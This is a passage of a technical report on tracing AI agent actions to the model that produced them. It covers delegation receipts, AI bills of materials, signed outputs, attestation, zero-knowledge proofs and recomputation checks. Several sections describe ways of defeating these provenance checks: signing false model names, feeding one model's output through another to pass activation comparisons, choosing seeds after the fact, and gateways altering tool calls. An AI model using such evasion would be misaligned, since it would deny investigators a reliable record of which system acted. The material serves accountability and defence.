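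Another individual draft at the IETF describes a receipt proving that an authorised person approved one specific action, once, and did not initiate it themselves. Such a receipt would be stronger evidence of approval for the $48,000 payment than a general permission to pay. But the person would probably still have approved the payment after seeing that vendor B had verified the invoice.

Signatures can also identify agents to parties that don't already know them. With Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its requests to websites, which check the signatures against a public key that the operator publishes. If the agents on the German wiki had signed their requests this way, its moderator could have identified their operator without relying on names and network addresses. But an operator that wants to stay hidden can leave its requests unsigned. In Agent2Agent, a provider can sign the card that describes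 its agent, which shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, but the card does not name the model.

China's proposed system would identify an agent's owner without revealing the owner's name to the services the agent uses. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains that one government agency can link a reference number to a person, and another can link the same number to the agent's key. A legal authority can learn who is behind an agent only by compelling both agencies. Services that require accountability receive a signed proof with each call and keep it.

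Investigators could therefore trace an action to a person even if the companies in between refused to help. Institutions rather than cryptography protect that person's identity, so a state willing to compel both agencies can identify anyone in the system. Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that run parts of the system. The paper predates the public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and reports no results from actual use.

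### The position of the standards bodies

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) describes a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. NIST invited comments until 2 April 2026 on topics including auditing and non-repudiation. As a consultation, the paper does not recommend a particular token or receipt.

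The IETF, by contrast, has too many proposals. According to minutes from 1 June (IETF, 2026), a participant had used Claude to search for drafts on agents and delegation and found 32 from the previous six months. Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation, and the group had not worked out how they overlapped. Charter text from the same month, which the group discussed on its mailing list, includes agents that act across several organisations.

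Work on the underlying parts is further along. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Parecki, Schwenkschuster and colleagues, 2026), a working-group draft, had reached a late stage of review by May, although one reviewer rated it "Not Ready". A separate group, WIMSE, is developing credentials that tie a key to a particular piece of running software. According to IETF notes from July, it hoped to finish them before the next meeting, in San Francisco.

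*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues for applying these existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta, so this approach has a good chance of wide adoption. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) addresses investigators' needs more directly. It proposes linking records of what the user intended, delegated and authorised to records of what the agent did.

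Until the working groups choose among these designs, two vendors can follow RFC 8693 and still record the same chain differently, so investigators should ask each company how its authorisation server adds and removes actors before drawing conclusions from a missing name.

### Authority and authorship

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key. Tracing that key to the model behind an action requires three more links, and each needs its own evidence.

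| Link | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signature to key | The matching public key | Rarely, if the software checks signatures properly |
| Key to agent instance | A register of which copy held the key | Several copies share the key, or someone steals it |
| Instance to model | A record of the served model | A gateway switches models, or someone relies on old settings |
| Model to decision | The transcript | The harness or a person chose the action |

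Tokens and receipts mostly help with the first two links, and even there they can't distinguish agents that share a key. In the Chinese system, sub-agents that use their parent's connection to the identity service also use the parent's key. He et al. acknowledge that investigators could then trace an action only to the parent and its sub-agents as a group. OpenAI's research agents created the same problem when they shared a credential for the package server.

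A stolen key is worse, because the evidence points to an innocent party. Nelson accepts that a thief with the user's key could sign receipts in the user's name. The user can revoke these receipts, but under the draft, anything an agent did before the revocation remains validly authorised. An investigator could therefore find a genuine signature and an intact log for an action the user never approved.

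The usual solution to key sharing is to give every running copy of an agent its own key. If the retailer's four copies of the purchasing agent had separate keys, vendor D's record would identify the third copy. This is practical for four copies, but an orchestrator may start hundreds of sub-agents that each run for a few minutes. The retailer would have to issue keys automatically and keep the register long after the sub-agents had stopped running. In the Chinese system, the owner has to register each new key, and sub-agents avoid this step by sharing a key.

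To reduce the risk of theft, designers keep keys inside a secure chip, where an intruder can't copy them, and use tokens that expire within minutes. These measures make theft much harder, but an intruder who controls the agent can still use the chip to sign. Surapani and colleagues also point out in their review that proving a program holds a key does not show that anyone authorised the task it is using the key for.

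If a key is bound to hardware attestation, the machine must also show what software it is running before it can use the key. In the invoice case, this could confirm that vendor B's machine was running the expected harness, but it would not identify the model, because Maple and Rowan both run on other companies' machines.

Companies could also connect keys to models through their own records. Surapani and colleagues suggest registering each agent's model or runtime, and list a model change as one reason to revoke a credential. If vendor B issued a new key whenever it changed models, the date of a signature would show which model it had requested, but not necessarily which one ran.

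Even so, a token that names the right copy of an agent saves investigators a lot of searching. In the invoice case, they could go straight from the payment to the third copy's transcript and find the verdict from vendor B. They could then ask vendors B and C for the records of that one answer, including the name of the model that produced it.

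## Bills of materials for models and agents

Investigators who find Rowan's name in vendor C's records still need to know who developed Rowan, which files the name referred to that day, which earlier model its developer started from, and which other products use Rowan. Companies can record these facts in advance in a bill of materials, a list of what a product contains.

Bills of materials already exist for ordinary software. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, the components inside those, and so on. In *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries ask for each component's producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, hash and dependencies. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used piece of code, a company can search its SBOMs for that code instead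 of inspecting every program it runs.

A company whose lists don't include the code should also be able to conclude that it is safe, but only if the lists are complete. CISA therefore wants authors to mark every gap and to distinguish facts they don't know from facts they are withholding. An investigator can then see whom to ask. A court could order vendor B to reveal what it withheld, but someone else has to supply what vendor B never knew.

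### An entry for vendor B's agent

The two common formats for these lists, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover AI, and a list that does so is called an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX, in which a machine-learning model is one type of component. SPDX 3 has an AI profile, an optional set of fields for facts such as a model's type, training, known limitations and degree of autonomy. The formats overlap enough that the software company JFrog lets users export the same model record in either one, as described in *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*.

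In the invoice example, vendor B's AIBOM for its checking agent might contain this CycloneDX entry, with the hash shortened:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "manufacturer": { "name": "Maple's developer" },
  "supplier": { "name": "Vendor C" },
  "name": "Maple",
  "version": "2.1",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...e41a" } ],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "Alder", "version": "1.0" }
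    ]
  }
}
```

The "ancestors" field shows that Maple's developer made it by further training an existing model, Alder. The sample entry in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* lists the base model in the same field.

The entry has separate fields for the manufacturer and the supplier because vendor C provides access to Maple but did not develop it. An investigator who found only "supplier: Vendor C" might blame the wrong company. CISA replaced "supplier name" with "component producer" in its minimum fields because the old term had proved ambiguous, particularly for distributors.

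The hash is computed from the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. It identifies a model more precisely than a name or version because any change to the weights changes the hash. But vendor B reaches Maple through a gateway and doesn't have the weights, so it would have to take the hash from Maple's developer or enter "unknown". Many commercial models are available only as online services, and their customers are in the same position.

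### Official guidance for AI

In 2023 CISA took the view that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should include AI models and the data they depend on (Institute for Security and Technology, *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents for such SBOMs, with seven groups of fields covering the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

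Thirteen of the fields describe a model, including its name, version, producer, hash and training. The description should include the model's lineage, meaning the models it derives from. For the whole system, the guidance suggests recording how data flows between components, including outside services and the protocols agents use to communicate. Vendor B could list vendor C's gateway there. The guidance is voluntary, whereas the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of digital products to have an ordinary SBOM from 11 December 2027.

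The working group considered adding a field for how much an AI system decides on its own, since this would help people judge the damage a compromised system could do. It left the field out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety rules.

CISA's July document adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 guidance, but the two differ on how many producers a model can have. CISA wants exactly one producer for each component. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows several, because one company may do the original training and another the fine-tuning. The G7 rule is better for attribution, since a list with a single producer and no lineage would omit the company that trained the base model.

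### Composer 2 and its base model

Cursor, the maker of the coding product in the PocketOS case, launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large amount of data, so a specialist could tell that Composer 2 had a base model, although the post did not name it.

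A developer known as Fynn found the underlying model's name within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each request and saw a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

An identifier is only a label, but Cursor had no obvious reason to put another company's model name in its own traffic unless it was using that model. Both companies then confirmed the connection. In a post from its Kimi account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation for Composer 2 and that Cursor used it under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 after comparing possible base models on coding knowledge and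 other measures. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that a Cursor co-founder called the original omission "a miss".

Customers can't count on Fynn's method to find a base model, because it worked partly by luck. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and VentureBeat reports that Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

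Suppose a researcher discovered that a particular phrase made Kimi K2.5 ignore its instructions. A customer whose AIBOM contained only the accurate entry "Composer 2, made by Cursor" would search it for Kimi, find nothing and wrongly rule out a problem. If the entry also listed Kimi K2.5 as an ancestor, the customer would know to test Composer 2 for the same weakness. They would still need the test because Cursor's own training, which Cursor said used about three quarters of the computing power behind Composer 2, might have removed the weakness.

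### How complete the lists are

The largest study of AIBOMs, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), measures how completely software can compile them from public model pages. It covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2.9 million on Hugging Face. For each model, a tool from the software security organisation OWASP read the page, wrote a CycloneDX list and scored it out of 100 for completeness. The mean score was 54.3, and the highest was 68.7.

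| Information | Share of lists that contain it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a version-control repository | 58.7% |
| Training or related datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Nearly every list had something in its description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. The study did not check whether the information was correct, so the 100% figure for versions shows only that the tool always filled in that field.

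The tool probably caused some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 lists. Many developers do describe intended use on their model pages, which suggests that the tool missed it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may have affected the results. The study is therefore better evidence of what automatically generated lists contain than of what developers have written.

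The more serious problem for identifying a model is that the study's fields include neither a hash of the weights nor the base model, so a list could get the top score with both missing. Many of the 269 top-scoring lists describe redistributed or compressed copies. A compressed copy has different files from the original and therefore a different hash, so an investigator would need the base-model field to connect the two.

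The sample also leaves out models that companies offer only as a service, including many behind commercial agents. Outsiders can't generate useful lists for these models from public pages, so customers depend on what the developer chooses to disclose.

### Signed model files

A hash in an AIBOM is useful only if investigators can trust whoever supplied it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a tool that lets developers sign their model files. A large model usually consists of many files, including the weights, the settings and the vocabulary it uses to split up text. The tool hashes each file and signs a list of the hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again and compare the results with the signed list to detect a change to any file.

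Developers can sign a model with a key they keep themselves or use Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to guard a key for years. The developer logs in to Sigstore through an existing account, and the service issues a certificate that links the account to a temporary key and expires within minutes. The developer's software signs the model with that key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public append-only log. If an intruder took over the account and signed a false version, the developer could find that signature in the log.

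A valid signature on the weights ties those exact files to a key or account, but does not show that the model is safe or that its developer was honest about its origin. Cursor, for example, could have signed Composer 2's weights without mentioning Kimi.

Software could record the base model more reliably during training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a research tool that produces a signed AIBOM during training, with hashes and details of the datasets and computing environment. If the tool also hashed the weights that training started from, an investigator could compare that hash with one computed from the published weights of a model such as Kimi K2.5. This would cover only training done with the tool, so a developer could still hide any earlier stage.

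### Agents, tools and prompts

A model's behaviour in an agent also depends on its instructions, its stored memory and the tools it can call. An ordinary AIBOM does not have to include any of these, but several proposals from 2026 would add them.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that would list system prompts, the agent's initial memory and the servers that provide its tools. The proposal has no prototype yet. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) focuses on tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol. Its list includes each tool's name, its parameters and the plain-language description that the model reads, because these affect which tools an agent calls. If vendor D reworded the description of its payment tool, Linden might start using the tool differently even though no model or software package had changed.

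*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) would record what an agent has permission to do, including its credentials, the data it can reach and the approvals it needs. It would refer to existing SBOMs and AIBOMs for everything else, so companies could keep the lists they already have. After an incident, investigators could compare the lists from before and after a change to see whether the agent had gained new permissions.

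Such a list would probably not have prevented the loss of PocketOS's database. If PocketOS had listed what it meant to give the agent, the list would have left out the token the agent found. To include that token, PocketOS would have needed software that searched every file the agent could read and tested what each credential allowed.

### A record for each run

The main limit of a bill of materials is that it shows which models could have acted but not which one did, because a gateway chooses between them when each request arrives. A careful AIBOM for vendor B's agent would list both Maple and Rowan. Knowing there were two candidates would help investigators, but they still wouldn't know which one had approved the invoice. If vendor B had listed only the model it normally requests, the AIBOM would point to Maple.

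CISA wants a new SBOM for every version of a product but warns that cloud software changes so often that the SBOMs could overwhelm both the companies sending them and those receiving them.

Two research proposals would make the list better reflect what happens at run time. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds a hash of the model file and settings such as the processor type and degree of compression. It is designed for secure research facilities, where the operator is more likely to have the file. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) uses software to detect code that a program loads while running. Vendor B could use such software to detect a new package on its own machine, but not vendor C's switch from Maple to Rowan.

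A simpler remedy is to keep the list as it is and have each run record which entry it used. CycloneDX is well suited to this. Under Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard*, a list can have a unique serial number and a version number, so a short reference can identify one entry in one version. Vendor B's record of the invoice check could look like this:

```
{
  "trace_id": "0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c",
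  "answer_id": "resp-7731",
  "requested_model": "Maple",
  "served_model": "Rowan",
  "bom_entry": "urn:cdx:5b1d2c7e-8f4a-4c39-9e60-2a7d41c8f0b3/4#rowan"
}
```

The last field refers to Rowan's entry in the fourth version of vendor B's AIBOM, which lists the model's developer and base model. Vendor B would store those details once and add only a few hundred bytes for each run. If Rowan's developer later announced a fault, vendor B could find every invoice that Rowan had checked and warn the affected customers. With the AIBOM alone, it would have to warn all its customers or guess which ones were affected.

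The record could also help prevent harm. If the gateway returned the name of a model not in the AIBOM, vendor B's harness could hold the verdict for a person to review. In the invoice case, this would have stopped the payment only if Rowan was missing from the AIBOM.

Vendor B would have to keep every old version of its AIBOM for as long as it kept the records that refer to them. The retailer would need access to the AIBOM to look up the entry, but vendor B might regard its choice of models as a trade secret. Vendor B could give the retailer the reference and show the AIBOM only to an investigator. The retailer would then have to persuade vendor B or a court before it learned anything about Rowan.

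The record's accuracy also depends on the served model's name, which vendor B gets from vendor C. If that name were wrong, or if Rowan's developer altered the model without changing its name or version, the reference would lead to the wrong description. Vendor B couldn't detect the mistake from a hash in the AIBOM, because it can't compare the hash with weights on another company's machine. It would need evidence from the machine that ran the model to show which weights produced the verdict.

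## Signed model outputs and proof of which model ran

In the invoice example, vendor B has to rely on vendor C's gateway for Rowan's name. If Rowan's developer signed every answer, vendor B could check the name for itself, and vendor C could not change it unnoticed. The signature would still be only the developer's claim about which model ran. Checking that claim requires evidence from the hardware, a mathematical proof or a second run of the model.

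### What a signature must cover

Suppose Rowan's developer signed only the text of the verdict, "This invoice matches a known supplier and is fit to pay." Anyone with a signed verdict on an honest invoice could attach it to the false one, and the signature would still be valid. To prevent this, the signature has to tie the verdict to several other facts.

| Signed item | What could happen without it |
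|---|---|
| Hash of the input | Someone attaches the verdict to a different invoice |
| Hash of the output | Someone changes "not fit to pay" to "fit to pay" |
| Model name and version | The signature identifies a company but no model |
| Time | Nobody can tell whether the answer came before or after a model update |
| Request number | Someone reuses an old answer to the same question |

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature of this kind that services could add to their existing responses. The signer hashes the request and the complete response, then signs the two hashes together. Model services usually return the model's name in the response, so the response hash covers it. The customer can supply a random request number, which makes a short prompt hard to guess from its hash.

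Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. AEX hashes each piece together with the hash of everything before it, so the final hash changes if someone removes, adds or reorders a piece. If a second model finishes an answer that the first began, as with Anthropic's fallback option, the signed response would need to identify both models.

### Signing and checking Rowan's verdict

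With AEX, the invoice check could go like this:

1. Vendor B's harness generates a random request number and sends it to vendor C with the prompt, asking for Maple.
2. Maple's provider returns a rate-limit error, so vendor C changes the model name in the request to Rowan. It signs a receipt containing the hashes of the request before and after the change.
3. Rowan's developer runs the model and hashes the request and the answer. It signs both hashes with the time and the request number, and includes vendor C's receipt.
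4. Vendor C passes the answer and the signature back to vendor B.
5. Vendor B gets the developer's public key from the developer's website and checks the signature. It then hashes its own copies of the prompt and answer and compares the results with the signed hashes.
6. Vendor B stores the signed record with the prompt and the answer.

If vendor C had altered the verdict or replaced Rowan's name with Maple's, the hashes in step 5 would not match. Without the receipt from step 2, vendor B would see a mismatch in the request and could not tell whether a legitimate fallback or tampering had caused it.

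The signed record contains only hashes, so Vendor B has to keep the prompt and the answer. With the record, the prompt and the answer, investigators could also prove that Rowan had received only the first page of the invoice.

Guan has tested AEX only on a local prototype, and acknowledges that a signature does not prove which weights ran. Rowan's developer could sign a false name, deliberately or because its signing software copied the name from an outdated setting. False names are a problem among resellers. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, in which about 46% of the tested endpoints failed a check of the model's identity.

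Signatures would help a lot against such resellers, who could not sign as the developer without its private key. They would help less against a dishonest developer, which could sign a false claim, though it could not easily disown that claim if its internal records later contradicted it.

### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI provide today

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that model providers attach nothing to their answers that an agent could use to verify where the answers came from. Anthropic and Google return data they call signatures, but these serve another purpose.

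Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The provider hides the full reasoning from customers, but the model may need it on the next turn, so the provider encrypts it and the customer's harness sends it back unread. Anthropic's *Thinking* calls this encrypted copy a signature, which Anthropic's service uses to check that Claude wrote the reasoning. In Anthropic's examples, each block of reasoning has a signature, but the answer text and tool calls do not. Google's *Thought signatures* describes similar data that Gemini models attach to tool calls and sometimes to text. OpenAI offers encrypted reasoning for customers who don't want their conversations stored.

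Only the provider can check encrypted reasoning blocks. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* examined blocks from Anthropic and OpenAI and concluded that they appear to use authenticated encryption, where the same secret key seals and checks the data. There is no public key, so an investigator would have to ask the provider or send the block back to see whether the service accepted it.

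Acceptance used to show very little. Cryptography Engineering found that both services accepted blocks from other accounts, and that OpenAI's also accepted blocks from other models. Anthropic has since tightened its checks. According to *Preserved thinking*, its service now returns an error on some models if anyone has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before a block. On Claude Fable 5.2 and three other models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it.

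An investigator could use this check to confirm what a model had received, but probably not what it answered. The verdict on an invoice comes after the reasoning block, so changing it would not affect the messages before the block. A changed verdict would cause an error only if the conversation continued and another block followed it. In the invoice case, vendor C's account made the request, so vendor B could not run the check even if it had kept the block.

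Google's signatures have other gaps. When a Gemini model makes several tool calls at once, only the first has a signature. Google also documents a setting that lets developers insert tool calls that Gemini did not generate, for example when they move a conversation from another model, so a tool call in a Gemini conversation does not prove that Gemini wrote it. Google says signatures work only with the family and tier of model that made them, but the service drops incompatible ones and answers anyway. An investigator could not determine from a successful request whether the signature matched the model.

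Under the C2PA standard, a camera, editing program or image generator can attach a signed history, called a content credential, to a media file. Guan notes that the standard covers the history of media rather than requests to a model and its answers. If the fraudster had forged the invoice with an image generator and had not removed the credential, it might reveal the forgery, but it would not help identify the model that checked the invoice.

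### Checks on the provider's claim

A verifier who doubts a signed model name can look for stronger evidence of which model ran. The methods differ in what the verifier must trust and which models they suit.

| Method | What the verifier must trust | Where it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | The chip makers, and the published description of the software | Open and closed models on recent server chips |
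| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography, and the link between a model's name and its published commitment | Selected answers, including from some large models |
| Recomputation | The verifier's own copy of the model | Open-weight models, or closed ones if the developer grants access |

### Hardware attestation

Some server chips can run a program in protected memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program starts, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a built-in key. A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with one that the program's publisher released. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a protected virtual machine together with NVIDIA's H100 or B200 AI chips.

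To link the machine to its answers, the protected program generates a key pair and includes the public key in the attestation. It then signs each answer with the private key, which never leaves the protected memory. The cloud provider io.net already does this, and *Don’t Trust, Verify* lists checks that io.net's customers can make on the chip, the software, the key and the signature. Anyone with the public information can verify the signatures.

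An attestation of the software does not always identify the model. If the program can load any weights the operator chooses, its hash is the same whether it runs Maple or Rowan. The attestation identifies Rowan only if the hash covers Rowan's weights or the program can load only those weights.

Developers of closed models may worry about putting their weights on someone else's machine. In a solution NVIDIA describes, the weights arrive encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also discuss using confidential computing to protect the customer's data and the developer's model.

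If a developer published a hash of closed weights and called it "Rowan 3.0", outsiders could verify the hash but couldn't inspect the weights or tell whether they had the advertised properties. Investigators could still use the hash to establish that the weights behind the false verdict were the same ones the developer later supplied for testing.

Attestation also adds little delay. *OpenPcc* (2026) runs language models on Intel and NVIDIA chips and reuses each attestation for a period, which reduces the added time to a few milliseconds per request. Researchers have broken the protections of several such chips, so an attestation is not conclusive. But few companies would forge one over an invoice, because doing so is much harder than typing a false name into a log.

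Attestation of the machine running the model doesn't cover the companies that relay the request. NanoGPT, a gateway that passes attestations on to its customers, warns in *TEE Verification* that readable text may still exist in gateways outside the protected memory. Vendor C could therefore read vendor B's prompt and might change it before Rowan received it. Vendor B would detect the change only if the signature covered the input.

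### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof would let Rowan's developer show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that ties the developer to one set of weights much as a hash does. To prove that an answer came from those weights, its software turns the model's arithmetic into equations and produces a proof that they all hold. The verifier checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. If the developer had run different weights, it could not produce a valid proof for that commitment.

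Such proofs have a reputation for being hopelessly slow, partly because of a misleading estimate. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) calculates that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from Llama-2-13B and 18 days to check it. The estimate assumes 986 seconds to generate a proof for each token and 803 seconds to check it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) repeats the estimate but describes the 986 seconds as the time to make a commitment and the 803 seconds as the time to prove one pass through the model.

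One pass can cover many tokens. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per token for each parameter, or number in the model's weights. At that rate, a proof covering about 2,000 tokens of Llama-2-13B would take 803 seconds, or around 13 minutes, rather than weeks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of the smaller Llama-2-7B but only 2.4 seconds to verify it.

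*Sable* takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter per token on Qwen2.5-32B, which is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, although part of the gain comes from a faster chip. At that rate, proving a 1,000-token invoice check would take roughly 15 to 25 seconds. *Sable* does not hide the weights, so it suits open-weight models best. It also describes a rival system, FlashProve, which does hide them and takes 0.56 picoseconds per token for each parameter in use, measured on a much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

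Not every system works at this scale. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation layer by layer, with proofs of only a few kilobytes for each part of a layer. However, it measured whole layers only in very small models and used those results to estimate the time for GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Few customers would accept an extra 20 seconds on every answer, but a developer could generate proofs later, and only for disputed answers. To do so, it would need to have kept the prompt, the answer and the random numbers used to choose the words. The original run must also have rounded its arithmetic exactly as the proof does, so the developer would have to plan for this before an incident.

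Weaker proofs can be much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the internal values from a run. It later reveals a small selection of them, which the verifier can check in about 12 milliseconds. The method assumes that different models' internal values are distinguishable. It also requires the provider to reveal some weights with each proof, which developers of closed models may not accept.

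### Recomputation checks

A verifier that has the model can run the same prompt again and compare the answers, but they often differ even when the provider is honest. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with how many requests the chip is handling at once. In tests of two Llama models, *MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the number of simultaneous requests changed between 0.3% and 0.6% of tokens. At 0.5% per token, a 500-token answer would match only about 8% of the time. After the first different token, the rest of the answer can also differ.

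TOPLOC, a method from Ong and colleagues, tolerates these small differences. While the model writes, the provider records the 128 largest values from its last internal layer once every 32 tokens. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in a single pass and compares the values. At most 28 of the 128 values differed in scale when the models were the same, even across different chips and software, compared with at least 125 when the models were different. Each record takes 258 bytes. Recording adds 0.26 milliseconds per token, and validation takes 81 milliseconds.

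Ong and colleagues report no errors in their tests, which also included changed prompts. They warn that small changes to a prompt or slight further training would be harder to detect. If Rowan's developer had made only a minor update on the morning of the invoice, TOPLOC might not have distinguished the new version from the old.

Karvonen and colleagues identify a more basic problem with methods that compare internal values. A record of those values shows that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A company that ran both models could feed Rowan's verdict to Maple and keep Maple's internal values. The record would pass the check even though Maple did not write the verdict. Karvonen and colleagues note that this would not save a dishonest provider money, since it would still have to run the expensive model. But after an incident, a company may care more about avoiding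 blame than about the cost of one extra run.

Their alternative, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of words. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds a random number to each score before it picks the highest total. If the provider and verifier start from the same seed, they get the same random numbers. For each token *i*:

total(*i*) = model's score(*i*) + temperature × random number(*i*)

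The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of token. The verifier calculates each token's total and subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. The difference is zero when the verifier and the provider pick the same token, as they did more than 98% of the time in tests. Rounding errors usually produce small differences, while a different model should produce larger or more frequent ones.

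Token-DiFR reliably detected a model compressed to 4 bits per weight within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and the method missed the smallest ones in one model when honest providers used a mixture of chips. A second version, which compares internal values, needed two tokens to detect the compressed model, but it can't show that the model wrote the text.

The number of tokens matters a lot in an investigation. Rowan's verdict was a single sentence, and Maple might have produced the same sentence from the same seed. A customer auditing a provider can combine thousands of answers, but someone investigating a single payment may have only one answer to check. The provider should also record the seed before it answers. Otherwise, it could search for a seed that makes a short answer look like Maple's.

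The main practical limit is that the verifier needs a copy of the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can check an open-weight model, but only the developer or an auditor with access could check a closed one. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes a check that doesn't need the full weights. It relies on a natural pattern in the probabilities a model gives to possible tokens, so an investigator would need those probabilities as well as the text.

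### Operators who do not sign

An operator of an open-weight model doesn't have to sign its answers, use attested hardware or keep the random seed. If the intruder at Hugging Face had been an outside attacker with a downloaded model, none of these methods would have forced the attacker to identify the model. Signatures mainly help when the companies in a delegation chain want to be able to prove what happened.

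Customers can still press reluctant companies to sign their outputs. The retailer could require a signed verdict from vendor B and hold any payment that relied on an unsigned one. AEX lets a customer mark a signature as required, so a service that can't provide one returns an error instead of an ordinary answer. In the invoice case, requiring a signature would have made it harder for vendor B to lose Rowan's name, but the signed verdict would still have been wrong.

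### From a signed output to an executed action

Proof that a model wrote a text does not show that a harness acted on an unaltered copy. Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent reaches Linden through a gateway. Linden outputs a request to pay the supplier's real account, and the gateway replaces the account number before forwarding it to the retailer. The retailer's log would then record Linden's request as one to pay the fraudster.

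Luo and colleagues found that 23 of 25 popular agent applications accept a user's own key or a service address of the user's choice. This allows a gateway between the agent and the model to read and alter every message. They cite a separate test of 428 such gateways, nine of which inserted code into models' answers. An encrypted connection doesn't prevent this because it ends at the gateway.

A scheme called sign-c has the provider sign the name and contents of each tool call and the reason the model stopped, which are the parts of an answer that determine what the agent does. A small program beside the agent checks the signature before anything runs. In tests, the scheme rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones, and added 0.0167% to response times.

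Luo and colleagues leave ordinary text and the model's name unsigned because gateways often reformat answers for legitimate reasons, which would break a signature on the whole response. Their method would therefore protect Linden's payment request but not Rowan's written verdict. Vendor B could have the signature cover the verdict by asking the model to submit it as a tool call. AEX covers the whole response but requires every gateway that changes anything to sign a receipt.

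The agent program has the expected key for each model in advance, so sign-c could also detect a change of model. If vendor B's program expected Maple's key, it would reject an answer signed with Rowan's, and vendor B would learn about the switch immediately. Vendor B would also lose the benefit of the fallback unless it had approved Rowan's key beforehand.

After the signature check, the harness still has to carry out the request, and Luo and colleagues assume it does so correctly. A faulty harness could send a payment twice or change the amount, and a person with access to it could type in a different account. In the July intrusion, some agents' transcripts showed one command when the machine had run another.

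To close this gap, investigators need records from both the tool and the model. Vendor D could keep a signed record of the account and amount in the payment request it received. Investigators could then compare this with Linden's signed tool call. If the two matched, the money went to the account specified in Linden's call. If they differed, the change happened after the signature check, and investigators should look first at the retailer's harness.

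## Statistical tests of which model wrote an output

When an operator signs nothing and keeps no trustworthy records, investigators may still have the text its agent produced. That text is evidence of which model wrote it, because models differ in the words they prefer, how they organise an answer and even which "random" numbers they pick. Investigators can test it in three ways. Model equality testing compares samples from a suspect service with samples from a known model. Model fingerprinting compares an output with examples from many models and picks the closest. Watermarking relies on a faint pattern that software added as the model wrote. All three give probabilities rather than proof, and they work much better on hundreds of answers than on the single sentence that approved the false invoice.

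### Comparing a service with a known model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test for customers who suspect that a service isn't running the model it sells. Unlike recomputation checks, it needs only text from the provider, with no internal values or random seeds. It has five steps:

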